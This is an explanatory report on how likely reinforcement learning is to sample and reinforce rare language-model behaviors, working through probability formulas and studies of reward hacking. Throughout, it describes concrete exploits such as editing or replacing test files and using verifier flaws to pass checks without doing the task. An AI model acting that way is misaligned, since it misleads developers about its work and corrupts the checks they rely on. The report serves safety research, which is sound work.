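# The Chance That Reinforcement Learning Samples a Rare Behavior

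## Rollouts, rewards and the argument from limited exploration

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on the results of its own attempts. The model attempts a task, a scoring rule assigns the outcome a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers apply it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and have used it mainly to improve mathematical reasoning and programming. Only attempts that the model makes receive a score, so training seems unable to reinforce a behavior that the model almost never produces. Some researchers have argued on similar grounds that training will not lead a model to extreme strategies. The usual reply is that a training run contains so many attempts that rare behaviors occur anyway.

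### How a training step works

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The policy produces a *rollout* by drawing tokens one at a time from these probabilities until it stops. A rollout is one complete attempt, including the model's written reasoning, any tool calls such as terminal commands, and the final answer. The draws are random, so two rollouts from the same prompt usually differ.

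The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI trained its reasoning models with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and published the settings in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each training step begins with a batch of prompts. For every prompt the policy samples a *group* of rollouts, sixteen in DeepSeek's case, and a reward function scores each one. The algorithm then computes the *advantage* of each rollout, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the average of its group:

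$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. The update makes the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. The algorithm also limits the size of each change and penalizes divergence from a reference copy of the model, which keeps the policy from shifting abruptly. If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes no reward signal.

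The reward often depends on the outcome alone. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions. It based the reward on rules that checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the output had the required format, but did not constrain how the model reached its answer.

This can go wrong in a coding task. Suppose the prompt asks the model to repair a faulty function in a project folder that also contains a test file. The model can write to every file in the folder, and the reward is 1 if all the tests pass at the end of the rollout and 0 otherwise. The developer intends the model to earn the reward by fixing the function, but a rollout can also earn it by editing the test file so that the tests pass whatever the function does. A behavior that earns reward without doing the intended task is an *exploit*, and researchers call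 the learning of exploits reward hacking.

Suppose that in a group of sixteen rollouts on a hard version of this task, fifteen try to repair the function and fail, and the sixteenth edits the tests. Only the sixteenth has a positive advantage, so the update favors editing the tests. If no rollout in a group touches the test file, the update has no successful edit to reinforce.

### What proponents of the argument have claimed

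The argument from limited exploration generalizes from that second group. Training cannot reward a strategy that no rollout contains. Extreme strategies, such as tampering with the machinery that computes the reward, are very improbable under the starting policy, so training should not find them, even if they would earn more reward than anything the model produces.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, made an argument of this kind in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He was disputing the belief that a very capable agent would come to pursue reward for its own sake. Some support for that belief comes from convergence theorems, which prove that certain algorithms eventually arrive at the policy with the highest reward. Turner objected that real systems do not meet the conditions of these theorems. An AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy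 itself, so real agents will not explore that thoroughly. By the same reasoning, he argued, the algorithm will not make an agent explore wireheading, which means seizing control of its own reward signal.

Turner's argument is narrower than a claim that rare exploits stay unlearned. It concerns the "reward optimizer", an agent that reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward, and a model that edits a test file need not be one. He added that he had not yet analyzed how starting from a pretrained language model affects his argument. He also considered what happens if the AI presses the reward button by accident early in training, and training then makes it more likely to press the button again. He proposed keeping the button away from the AI until it can model the effects of pressing it. In the coding example, this amounts to making the test file read-only,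 which is sensible but doesn't rely on the exploit being rare.

Other alignment researchers disagreed in the comments about how much incomplete exploration affects what an agent learns. Paul Christiano doubted that it would lead an agent to learn "task completion" instead of "reward" unless the two coincided perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Steve Byrnes thought incomplete exploration was very important. He argued that an agent that understands its situation can decline to try an addictive drug, just as it can decline to drop an anvil on its own head, and so never receive the reward that would have changed it. Richard Ngo added that even without such deliberate avoidance, an agent might learn other goals before training finished. The sampling argument requires only that the behavior have a low probability, not that the agent have the foresight Byrnes's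 mechanism needs, and it is the version that can be checked with arithmetic.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) give experimental evidence for a related claim in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but with tens or hundreds of samples the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. In a smaller comparison on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In a sample of LiveCodeBench programming tasks, however,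 the trained model solved one problem that the base model did not.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes a model sample more efficiently from reasoning paths it already had. They suggested an explanation similar to the argument from limited exploration. The space of possible texts is so vast that habits from pretraining determine what the policy samples, and most departures from those habits are nonsense and get no reward. But they limited the conclusion to current methods, and thought that better exploration, longer training or extended interaction with an environment might overcome the limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) challenges the conclusion, asserting in its full title that training can go beyond the base model.

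The finding concerns mathematical, coding and visual reasoning, and it is less reassuring about exploits than it might appear. Yue and colleagues counted an ability as present in the base model if it appeared at least once in up to 1,024 samples of a problem. By that standard, a model that edits the test file once in a thousand rollouts already has the exploit, and existing behaviors are the ones that reinforcement learning makes common.

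EleutherAI, a research group that builds and studies open language models, stated the safety argument in terms of rates in its work on early indicators of reward hacking. If the rate of hacking were many orders of magnitude too low for a hack to be likely among the completions in a run, one could conclude that the run was very unlikely to produce a reward hacker. EleutherAI cautioned that an estimate of this rate can come out far too low, because many different strings of text produce a hack and the estimate can miss the most probable ones. It added that a developer who measures one kind of hack precisely may overlook a more probable kind.

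### The reply from the number of rollouts

The strongest form of the reply, that millions of rollouts make rare events certain, overstates the mathematics. If a behavior has probability p in each rollout, the chance that it occurs at least once in N rollouts is 1−(1−p)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows but never reaches it when p is between 0 and 1. Researchers who run the experiments have also put the point more carefully.

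Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from a company that provides infrastructure for reinforcement learning, is the bluntest of them. It states that there is "no safe rarity threshold" and that rare hacks are slow to emerge but possible. But according to the same post, a hack can emerge only if the policy has some probability of producing it, the hidden reward varies between rollouts in a batch, and the legitimate task doesn't dominate the update. The claim about rarity is also broader than the evidence for it. Prime Intellect secretly rewarded a small model for using a particular word in a story, and the rarest word it tested appeared in 0.16% of outputs before training. At that rate, the word would appear about 20 times in a run of 12,800 rollouts even if the model learned nothing. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens to a behavior with a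 probability of one in a million.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, likewise wrote that loopholes in a training environment may allow reinforcement learning to discover hacks that are rare at first and rapidly amplify them. But they found that hacks with a higher initial rate did not always take over sooner.

There is also evidence on the other side. EleutherAI reported in *Investigating reward hacking* that its first attempts to elicit hacking directly through reinforcement learning failed. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems, with another language model judging its answers. Some judges accept empty tricks, such as a lone opening bracket, as correct solutions. In a control run, where the researchers had not planted any of these tricks in the model beforehand, 5 of 76,800 rollouts contained one, but exploitation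 never set in. According to Lyu and colleagues, exploitation requires both that the policy sample the pattern and that the judge reward it. An argument based only on the large number of rollouts leaves out this condition.

### How many rollouts a run contains

The total number of rollouts in a run is the number of training steps times the prompts per step times the rollouts per prompt. Many developers and researchers report the product of the last two as a single batch size. The table includes another small experiment, *Steering RL Training* (2025), which is similar to the test-file example. In it, a four-billion-parameter model solved programming problems in a setting where its code could replace the function that ran the tests.

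| Training run | Steps | Rollouts per step | Total rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect | 100 | 128 | 12,800 |
| *Steering RL Training* | 200 | 256 | 51,200 |
| Lyu and colleagues | 300 | 32 × 8 = 256 | 76,800 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* (R1-Zero model) | 10,400 | 32 × 16 = 512 | 5,324,800 |

The DeepSeek total comes from multiplying the published settings. This report uses "rollout" for a single output, while DeepSeek-AI uses it for a sampling phase that yields 8,192 outputs, enough for sixteen training steps. The run was about 70 times the size of the largest of the small experiments in the table, so a behavior could be too rare to expect in the small run and still be likely to appear in the large one. The DeepSeek run dates from January 2025 and should not be treated as an upper limit for later training.

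Deng and colleagues recorded more than 19.3 million rollouts in 2026, spread over 325 separate runs, an average of roughly 59,000 each. A rollout that contains the behavior in one run does not change the policy in any other run. Pooling the runs raises the chance that a researcher sees the behavior somewhere, but it does not give any single policy more opportunities to learn it.

The DeepSeek total is similarly divided among many questions. Its 10,400 steps of 32 questions amounted to 1.6 passes through the training set, which implies about 208,000 different questions and only about 26 rollouts for each. An exploit that works on only one question therefore had about 26 chances to appear, compared with more than five million for an exploit that works on every question.

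The dispute therefore depends on three quantities that can't be worked out from the total number of rollouts. The first is the probability of the behavior, and the behavior has to be clearly defined, because one exact edit to the test file is far less probable than the whole class of edits that would make the tests pass. The *base rate*, written p, is the probability that one rollout of the starting policy produces any edit in that class.

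Let N be the number of *relevant rollouts*, those in which the behavior is possible. Suppose the behavior is editing the test file, and the model can write to that file in only 1% of the tasks. If the developer samples all tasks equally often, a run of DeepSeek's size includes about 53,000 relevant rollouts.

The remaining quantity is how much a hit changes the policy. An edit that leaves a syntax error in the test file earns no reward. Even a successful edit has no advantage over its group if the other fifteen rollouts repaired the function properly, because all sixteen score 1.

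## The chance of at least one occurrence in N rollouts

A rollout that contains the behavior is a *hit*, and any other rollout is a *miss*. If the base rate is p, a rollout is a miss with probability 1−p. The chance of at least one hit is easiest to calculate from the chance of no hits, because many combinations of hits and misses include at least one hit, but only one combination has none.

Take p = 1%. One rollout misses with probability 0.99, two rollouts both miss with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, and a hundred rollouts all miss with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.366. Every other outcome contains at least one hit, so the chance of a hit somewhere in the hundred is 63.4%. For N rollouts the same steps give

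$$P(\text{at least one hit}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

For rare behaviors there is a simpler version. The natural logarithm of 1−p equals −p − p²/2 − p³/3 and so on, and when p is small the terms after the first hardly matter. So (1−p)^N, which is the same as e^(N ln(1−p)), is close to e^(−Np), and

$$P(\text{at least one hit}) \approx 1-e^{-Np}$$

N rollouts at base rate p produce an average of Np hits, called the *expected hits*. Two runs with the same Np have almost the same chance of a hit. For example, a one-in-a-thousand behavior is about as likely to appear in 2,000 rollouts as a one-in-a-million behavior is in 2 million.

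The approximation is very accurate in the range that matters here. Dümbgen, Samworth and Wellner (2019), in *Bounding distributional errors via density ratios*, cite Barbour and Hall's 1984 proof that the error is at most (1−e^(−Np))p, which is less than p. In the example with p = 1%, the approximation gives 63.2% instead of 63.4%. For a behavior with a probability of one in a million, the error is at most 0.0001 percentage points. The approximation always slightly underestimates the chance of at least one occurrence.

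### What the formula assumes

The formula uses the same p for every rollout, but some prompts are more likely than others to produce a behavior. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives each prompt its own probability, p_i, and multiplies the chances that the behavior doesn't occur, so the formula becomes 1−∏(1−p_i).

It also treats the rollouts as independent. This is reasonable for ordinary sampling, where the policy samples each rollout's tokens afresh. But it is easy to miscount the draws. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes evaluations that count the test cases run on one program as separate attempts to write it. The same mistake is possible with long agentic tasks. A rollout with fifty terminal commands is one draw, and p already includes the chance that any of those commands edits the test file.

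Dependence between rollouts would leave the expected number of hits unchanged but cluster the hits. Suppose a developer saved computation by starting all sixteen rollouts of a group from the same opening, and this opening determined whether the model edits the tests. Each group would then be all hits or all misses, so the run would contain only N/16 independent draws. At Np = 1, the chance of at least one hit would fall from 63% to about 6%.

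Training breaks the last assumption, that the policy stays the same. The assumption holds exactly for rollouts sampled between two updates, such as the 8,192 in each sampling phase of *DeepSeek-R1*. Over a whole run, p drifts. Even before the behavior is first rewarded, updates that reinforce other things can make it more or less probable. In an extreme example, EleutherAI trained a model on written examples of some kinds of coding exploit, instead of with rewards, and the model's measured rate of other kinds of exploit rose from 0.029% to 61%.

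For a whole training run, the formula gives the chance of at least one occurrence if the policy stayed as it was at the start. If p changes but the developer can measure it during training, the developer can replace Np with the number of rollouts at each step times p at that step, summed over all steps.

### How the chance depends on p and N

The table gives the chance of at least one occurrence, where N counts only relevant rollouts. The DeepSeek run had 5.3 million rollouts in total, which falls between the columns for 10^6 and 10^8.

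| Base rate p | N = 10^4 | N = 10^6 | N = 10^8 | N = 10^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | >99.99% | >99.99% | >99.99% | >99.99% |
| 10^-3 | >99.99% | >99.99% | >99.99% | >99.99% |
| 10^-4 | 63% | >99.99% | >99.99% | >99.99% |
| 10^-5 | 9.5% | >99.99% | >99.99% | >99.99% |
| 10^-6 | 1.0% | 63% | >99.99% | >99.99% |
| 10^-7 | 0.1% | 9.5% | >99.99% | >99.99% |
| 10^-8 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% | >99.99% |
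| 10^-9 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% | >99.99% |
| 10^-10 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 10^-11 | 0.00001% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10^-12 | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

Most entries are close to 0% or close to 100%. When Np is well below 1, the chance is roughly Np, so a run ten times as long has roughly ten times the chance of sampling the behavior. The argument from limited exploration works in this range. A behavior with a probability of one in a trillion has a 0.0001% chance of appearing in a million rollouts, and a hundred million rollouts raise that to only 0.01%.

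When Np, the average number of occurrences in N rollouts, is 1, the chance of at least one occurrence is 63%. For example, if a behavior has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each rollout, about 37% of runs of a million rollouts would contain no occurrences, another 37% exactly one, and the remaining 26% two or more. The chance of at least one occurrence rises to 95% at Np = 3, and at Np = 10 only about one run in 22,000 would have none.

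The chance of at least one occurrence rises from 1% to 99% as Np rises from 0.01 to 4.6, a factor of about 460. The base rates in the table differ by a factor of ten billion, so a base rate picked without regard to N will usually give a chance near 0% or 100%.

Solving the formula for N gives the number of rollouts needed for a chosen chance q:

$$N = \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln(1-q)}{p}$$

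If a behavior has a small probability p of occurring in each rollout, it takes about 0.69/p rollouts to have a 50% chance of seeing it at least once, about 3/p for a 95% chance and about 4.6/p for a 99% chance. For a one-in-a-million behavior, that is 690,000, 3 million and 4.6 million rollouts. The average wait for the first occurrence is 1/p, or a million rollouts. This is longer than the 690,000 needed for a 50% chance because a minority of runs go a very long time without the behavior, which raises the average. If p stays the same, earlier rollouts without the behavior don't make it more likely in later ones. After a million rollouts without it, the chance of seeing it in the next million is still 63%.

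By the same calculation, in a run of DeepSeek's size, a behavior that is possible on every question has a 99% chance of appearing at least once if its probability per rollout is about one in 1.2 million, and a 50% chance if its probability is about one in 7.7 million. The chance falls below 1% only for behaviors rarer than about one in 530 million. But an exploit that works on a single question can appear in only about 26 of the run's rollouts, so its probability per rollout must be 2.6% for it to have a 50% chance of appearing.

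### One training step

The small coding experiment in which a model could replace the function that ran its tests is a convenient case, because its researchers reported both quantities. Before training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of its outputs, and each training step sampled 256 rollouts. The expected number of hits in the first step was therefore

$$Np = 256 \times 0.0009 \approx 0.23$$

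and the chance of at least one was 1−0.9991^256, or 21%. If the policy had not changed, the chance would have reached 50% after about 3 steps, 95% after 13 and 99% after 20. The full run of 51,200 rollouts would have contained about 46 hits on average, so there was practically no chance that the behavior would never appear. Some of these hits would have been failed attempts, which earn no reward.

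The chance of at least one hit in a particular group of sixteen rollouts was much lower, at 1−0.9991^16, or 1.4%. A step contained sixteen such groups, which gives the same 21% chance for the whole step. The chance of two hits in one group was about 0.01%, so at this base rate training almost always compared a hit with fifteen misses.

### The chance of repeated hits

A single hit may not be enough for the policy to learn a behavior, so it is also useful to know the chance of ten hits, or of several hundred. The probability of exactly j hits in N rollouts is

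$$\binom{N}{j}p^j(1-p)^{N-j}$$

where the first factor counts the ways to choose which j rollouts are the hits. When p is small and N is large, this is close to the Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number of hits. Writing λ for Np, the probability of exactly j hits is approximately e^(−λ)λ^j/j!. Subtracting the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k−1 hits from 1 leaves the chance of at least k:

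$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ hits}) \approx 1-e^{-\lambda}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\lambda^j}{j!}$$

For k = 1, the sum has one term, equal to 1, and the formula reduces to 1−e^(−Np). For k = 10 and three expected hits (Np = 3), the sum's ten terms add up to 20.06. Multiplying by e^(−3) gives 0.9989, the chance of fewer than ten hits. A run with a 95% chance of at least one hit therefore has only a 0.11% chance of at least ten, and a negligible chance of 300.

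One can find how much larger p or N must be to get more hits by fixing the chance of getting at least that many and solving for the expected number of hits.

| Hits required | Np for an even chance | Np for a 95% chance | Np for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.69 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| At least 10 | 9.7 | 15.7 | 18.8 |
| At least 300 | 300 | 329 | 342 |

A 95% chance of at least ten occurrences takes about five times as many rollouts as a 95% chance of at least one, and a 95% chance of at least 300 takes about 110 times as many. At a base rate of one in a million, that is 3 million rollouts for one occurrence, 15.7 million for ten and 329 million for 300. If the number of rollouts is fixed, the base rate has to rise by the same factors instead. In a run of DeepSeek's size, a behavior has a 95% chance of occurring at least once if its base rate is about one in 1.8 million, at least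 ten times if it is about one in 340,000, and at least 300 times if it is about one in 16,000.

A run has a 95% chance of at least one hit when the expected number of hits, Np, is 3. For the same chance of at least 300 hits, Np needs to be about 330, only 10% more than the number wanted. The margin is proportionally smaller because the standard deviation of the number of hits is the square root of Np, which is small relative to Np when Np is large. Luck therefore has a large effect on when the first hit comes but very little on whether a run contains hundreds.

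These figures again assume that p stays at its starting value. If the first few rewarded hits make the behavior more common, the rest of the 300 come sooner. Ten and 300 are only examples, and the formula doesn't give the number of hits a policy needs to learn a behavior.

### The same formula as pass@k

The measure *pass@k*, which Yue and colleagues used, is based on the same calculation. If one attempt solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves it is 1−(1−p)^k. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark's pass@k as the average of this chance over its problems, each with its own p. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) also applies pass@k to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its safeguards.

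*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k, a metric from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues, to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. In the main result, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100 samples per problem. One problem printed in the paper had a success rate of 0.5% per sample. By the formula, ten samples have a 4.9% chance of solving it at least once, and 100 samples have a 39% chance.

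This also helps interpret the results of Yue and colleagues, who drew at most 1,024 samples per problem. A model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 samples, so about a third of such problems would look unsolvable. Even if a model fails a thousand times, p may still be large enough to matter in a run with millions of rollouts.

It might seem natural to estimate pass@k by measuring the success rate in some samples and putting it into the formula. Chen and colleagues showed that this gives too low an answer on average. They proposed drawing n samples, with n at least as large as k, counting the c correct ones, and calculating

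$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that k samples picked from the n without replacement are all failures. If one of 200 samples is correct and k is 100, this estimate is 50%, because the correct sample has an even chance of being picked. Putting the measured rate of 0.5% into the simple formula gives 39%.

An unbiased estimate requires n to be at least k. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) derives this from a theorem of Kolmogorov, by which n samples allow an unbiased estimate of a polynomial in p only if its degree is at most n. The polynomial 1−(1−p)^k has degree k. A developer who samples a model 10,000 times before a run of five million rollouts therefore can't get an unbiased estimate of the chance of at least one occurrence in the run. Any forecast requires an added assumption about p that the developer can't check with those samples.

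### Why errors in p usually matter more

The approximation depends only on the product Np, so a tenfold error in p affects the result as much as a tenfold error in N. In practice, errors in p tend to be far larger. A developer can count the rollouts in a run, and an outsider can often calculate the total from published settings. The number of relevant rollouts is less certain because it depends on judging which tasks allow the behavior, but for a known exploit a developer can check a sample of the tasks. For an exploit that nobody has thought of, the estimate of N may also be far off.

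An estimate of p can be far off. In work on early indicators of reward hacking, EleutherAI researchers started the model's reasoning with text that led toward an exploit, counted how often an exploit followed, and corrected for how improbable the opening text was. At the first checkpoint, this method gave an exploit rate of 3.0 × 10^-9, while direct sampling gave 2.9 × 10^-4, almost 100,000 times as high. In a run of 100,000 rollouts, the lower rate implies a 0.03% chance of at least one exploit, and the higher rate implies about 29 exploits on average. The direct measurement is rough because it rests on two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but it could hardly be wrong by a factor near 100,000.

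Jones and colleagues had more success with a related problem. They sampled between 100 and 1,000 prompts and used them to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output for any single prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated the true value 72% of the time. These forecasts concern the prompt most likely to produce a harmful output, not the average over prompts, so their accuracy is only a rough guide to how well one could forecast a base rate.

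Errors of this size do not always change the conclusion. If a developer expects 1,000 hits but has overestimated p by a factor of 100, the correct expectation is 10 hits, and the behavior is still almost certain to appear. If the developer expects 0.01 hits and has underestimated p by the same factor, the true chance of at least one hit is 63% instead of 1%. A claim that a run will not sample some behavior is therefore reliable only if the estimated Np is below 1 by a factor larger than the plausible error in p.

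A single best guess at p can also mislead when the uncertainty is wide. Suppose a developer plans 100,000 rollouts and thinks the base rate is equally likely to be 10^-9 or 10^-4. An occurrence is very unlikely at the lower rate and nearly certain at the higher one, so the overall chance is about 50%. Using the geometric mean of the two rates, about 3 × 10^-7, would give a chance of only 3%.

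## The probability of one exact trajectory and of a class of behaviors

One way to estimate p is to write out an example of the behavior and calculate the probability that the policy produces it. This takes one pass through the model and gives the exact probability of that text. But p is the total probability of every text in which the policy carries out the behavior, so it can be more than a hundred orders of magnitude larger.

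### The probability of one exact output

A *trajectory* is the exact sequence of tokens in one rollout. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the prompt and T is the number of tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 have a joint probability of 0.09. In a task with tools, the trajectory also contains text that the tools return, such as error messages. The product excludes that text because the policy doesn't generate it.

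For long outputs, it is easier to add logarithms than to multiply probabilities. The negative natural logarithm of a token's probability, measured in *nats*, is 0 for a token that is certain, 0.69 for one with a probability of 50% and 4.6 for one with a probability of 1%. If the tokens of a 600-token output average 0.5 nats, they total 300 nats, and the output has a probability of e^(−300), or about 10^(−130). A run of DeepSeek's size would have to be repeated more than 10^123 times to produce that exact text once on average.

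If the policy correctly repairs the faulty function with an ordinary 600-token answer, that exact output also had a probability of about 10^(−130), even though the policy produces some output every time.

### Entropy and the typical set

A biased coin works the same way, and its probabilities are easier to calculate. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone tosses it 1,000 times. Any particular sequence with exactly 100 tails has a probability of about 10^(−141), but there are about 6 × 10^139 such sequences, so exactly 100 tails comes up about 4% of the time. Between 70 and 130 tails come up more than 99% of the time. The most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads. It is about 10^95 times as probable as any particular sequence with 100 tails, but it is only one sequence, so in practice it never comes up.

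Information theorists call the sequences that make up nearly all the outcomes the *typical set*. The *entropy* of the distribution gives both the size of this set and the probability of its members:

$$H = -\sum_y P(y \mid x)\ln P(y \mid x)$$

A policy's entropy, H, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability of an output sampled from it. A typical output has a probability of about e^(−H), and there are about e^H such outputs, which together hold nearly all the probability. A policy with an entropy of 300 nats has about e^300, or 10^130, typical trajectories, and nearly every rollout is one of them.

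*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) applies this to language models and defines the *branching factor* as e^(H/T), the effective number of plausible next tokens at an average step. An entropy of 0.5 nats per token gives a branching factor of 1.65. A policy with fewer than two plausible tokens at a typical step can still produce 10^130 different outputs in 600 steps.

Yang and colleagues show, with a simplified version of an earlier proof, that the average negative log-probability of the tokens in a long output comes close to the average entropy of the choices the model faced along the way. Language models are less regular than coins, though, because one output may pass through more uncertain stretches than another. If two 600-token outputs differ by 0.05 nats per token, their probabilities differ by a factor of about 10^13. The figure of 10^(−130) is therefore only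 a rough central estimate, but no plausible correction would make an exact text likely to recur.

### Measured entropy in reasoning models

The assumed 0.5 nats per token lies between two published measurements of open reasoning models from 2025. Yang and colleagues measured a branching factor of 1.23, or about 0.21 nats per token, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B on science and mathematics questions. In *Shorthand for Thought*, Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) used QwQ-32B to score its own reasoning, and their figures average about 0.86 nats per token. Part of the gap arises because Yang and colleagues sampled at a low temperature and discarded unlikely tokens, both of which reduce entropy. A typical 600-token output has a probability of about 10^(−54) at the lower rate and 10^(−224) at the higher rate.

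Reasoning models also write much more than 600 tokens. Zhao and colleagues found that QwQ-32B averaged 4,441 tokens per output on 500 mathematics problems. At 0.86 nats per token, the probability of a typical output of that length is about 10^(−1,650).

Individual tokens differ widely from the averages. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens were often words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", which can turn the reasoning in a new direction, while the low-entropy ones mostly completed a word, a piece of code or a formula. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found a similar pattern in 45.9 million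 tokens from three other models.

A policy with low entropy can still produce a rare behavior. Suppose the policy has two possible continuations, with probabilities of 99.87% and 0.13%. The entropy of the choice is just under 0.01 nats, so the token looks almost determined. But if the unlikely continuation led to an edit of the test file, a run of 51,200 rollouts would contain about 67 such edits. Entropy weights each possibility by its probability, so behaviors with a probability of one in a thousand or one in a million barely affect it.

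Sampling settings can make such a continuation impossible. In nucleus sampling, which Yang and colleagues used, the sampler keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, such as 90%, and gives all others a probability of zero. In the example, it would keep the 99.87% continuation and discard the other. The policy might still reach the test file by another route, but it would never produce the discarded continuation, however many rollouts the developer sampled. A measurement of p therefore applies only to the sampling settings the developer used.

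Reinforcement learning tends to reduce entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. In *DeReason* (2026), a base model's entropy fell from about 2.0 to below 0.10, while the entropy of a model that had first learned from written examples started at about 0.30 and declined more slowly. If the *DeReason* figures are in nats, the typical probability of a 600-token output from the base model rose from about 10^(−521) to more than 10^(−26).

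*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models whose entropy collapses fail to explore new reasoning paths effectively, which gives some support to the argument from limited exploration. It also reports that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy, so a collapse is not inevitable. A fall in entropy also does not show which behaviors have disappeared, because a policy that edits the test file in nearly the same words in every rollout would have very low entropy too.

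### Adding up the members of a class

A *behavior class* is the set of all trajectories that count as the same behavior. Each rollout follows exactly one trajectory, so the probability of the class B is the sum of the probabilities of its members:

$$P(B \mid x) = \sum_{y \in B} P(y \mid x)$$

The base rate p is this sum averaged over the prompts on which the behavior is possible.

Suppose the policy tampers with the tests in one rollout in a thousand, in a project where four files control how the tests run. Rollouts with tampering can differ in many ways. The table gives illustrative numbers and treats all versions of the tampering as equally likely.

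| What can vary | Examples | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the edit | which repairs the model considers, and in what words | 10^100 |
| File | the test file, or a settings file that loads before it | 4 |
| Command | an editing tool, a search-and-replace command, a short script | 5 |
| Edit | delete a check, change an expected value, skip a test | 50 |
| Closing message | how the model describes its work | 10^10 |

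At 0.5 nats per token, about 460 tokens of reasoning are enough for 10^100 versions. The product of the last column is 10^113 trajectories. They share a total probability of 10^(−3), so each has a probability of 10^(−116), far below even 10^(−100). A run of 51,200 rollouts would still contain about 51 trajectories from the class, almost certainly all with different texts.

The number of versions does not itself make the class probable. The total of 10^(−3) was an assumption, and a class with 10^113 members would have a probability of only 10^(−20) if each member had a probability of 10^(−133). What matters is how often the policy turns to the tests after whatever it has written so far. Writing z for the reasoning before the edit, the class probability is

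$$P(B \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(B \mid x, z)$$

The probabilities of all the possible versions of z add up to 1, so this is the average chance of a test edit across all the reasoning the policy might produce. If 1% of rollouts reach a point where several repairs have failed, and the policy edits the tests in 10% of those and in no others, p is 10^(−3). The calculation doesn't depend on the number of ways to word the reasoning. It also doesn't require the choices to be independent, which was assumed in the table for simplicity.

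Adding up the probabilities of a class's members raises the total much less when every member needs the same improbable element. Suppose an exploit works only if the code contains a password of eight tokens, and the policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of writing each token at the right place. The password then has a probability of 10^(−24) at any given position. Even if it could begin at several thousand positions, the class would have a probability of only around 10^(−20), no matter how much everything else could vary. The argument from limited exploration is strong against this kind of exploit unless something in the prompt reveals the password.

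### EleutherAI's attempt to estimate the probability of an exploit

EleutherAI used a method meant for estimating the rate of exploits too rare to observe directly. One of its estimates was almost 100,000 times lower than the measured exploit rate.

The researchers used programming problems whose verifier, the program that checks answers, had a deliberate flaw. For example, one verifier wrote the expected answers into a module that the submitted code could read, and another skipped all its tests if it found a certain phrase in the code. A solution counted as an exploit if it passed the flawed verifier but failed a secure version without the flaw. The researchers kept only problems that another model, DeepSeek Chat V3, had failed to solve, and added a hint to each prompt with enough information to carry out the exploit.

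EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on written examples of 14 kinds of exploit. The researchers saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals and tested them on problems with ten other kinds of exploit. The main analysis left out two of the ten, hardcoded answers and deliberately slow code, because poor programming can produce them by accident. The researchers measured the exploit rate directly at the early checkpoints by sampling 64 attempts per problem and counting the exploits.

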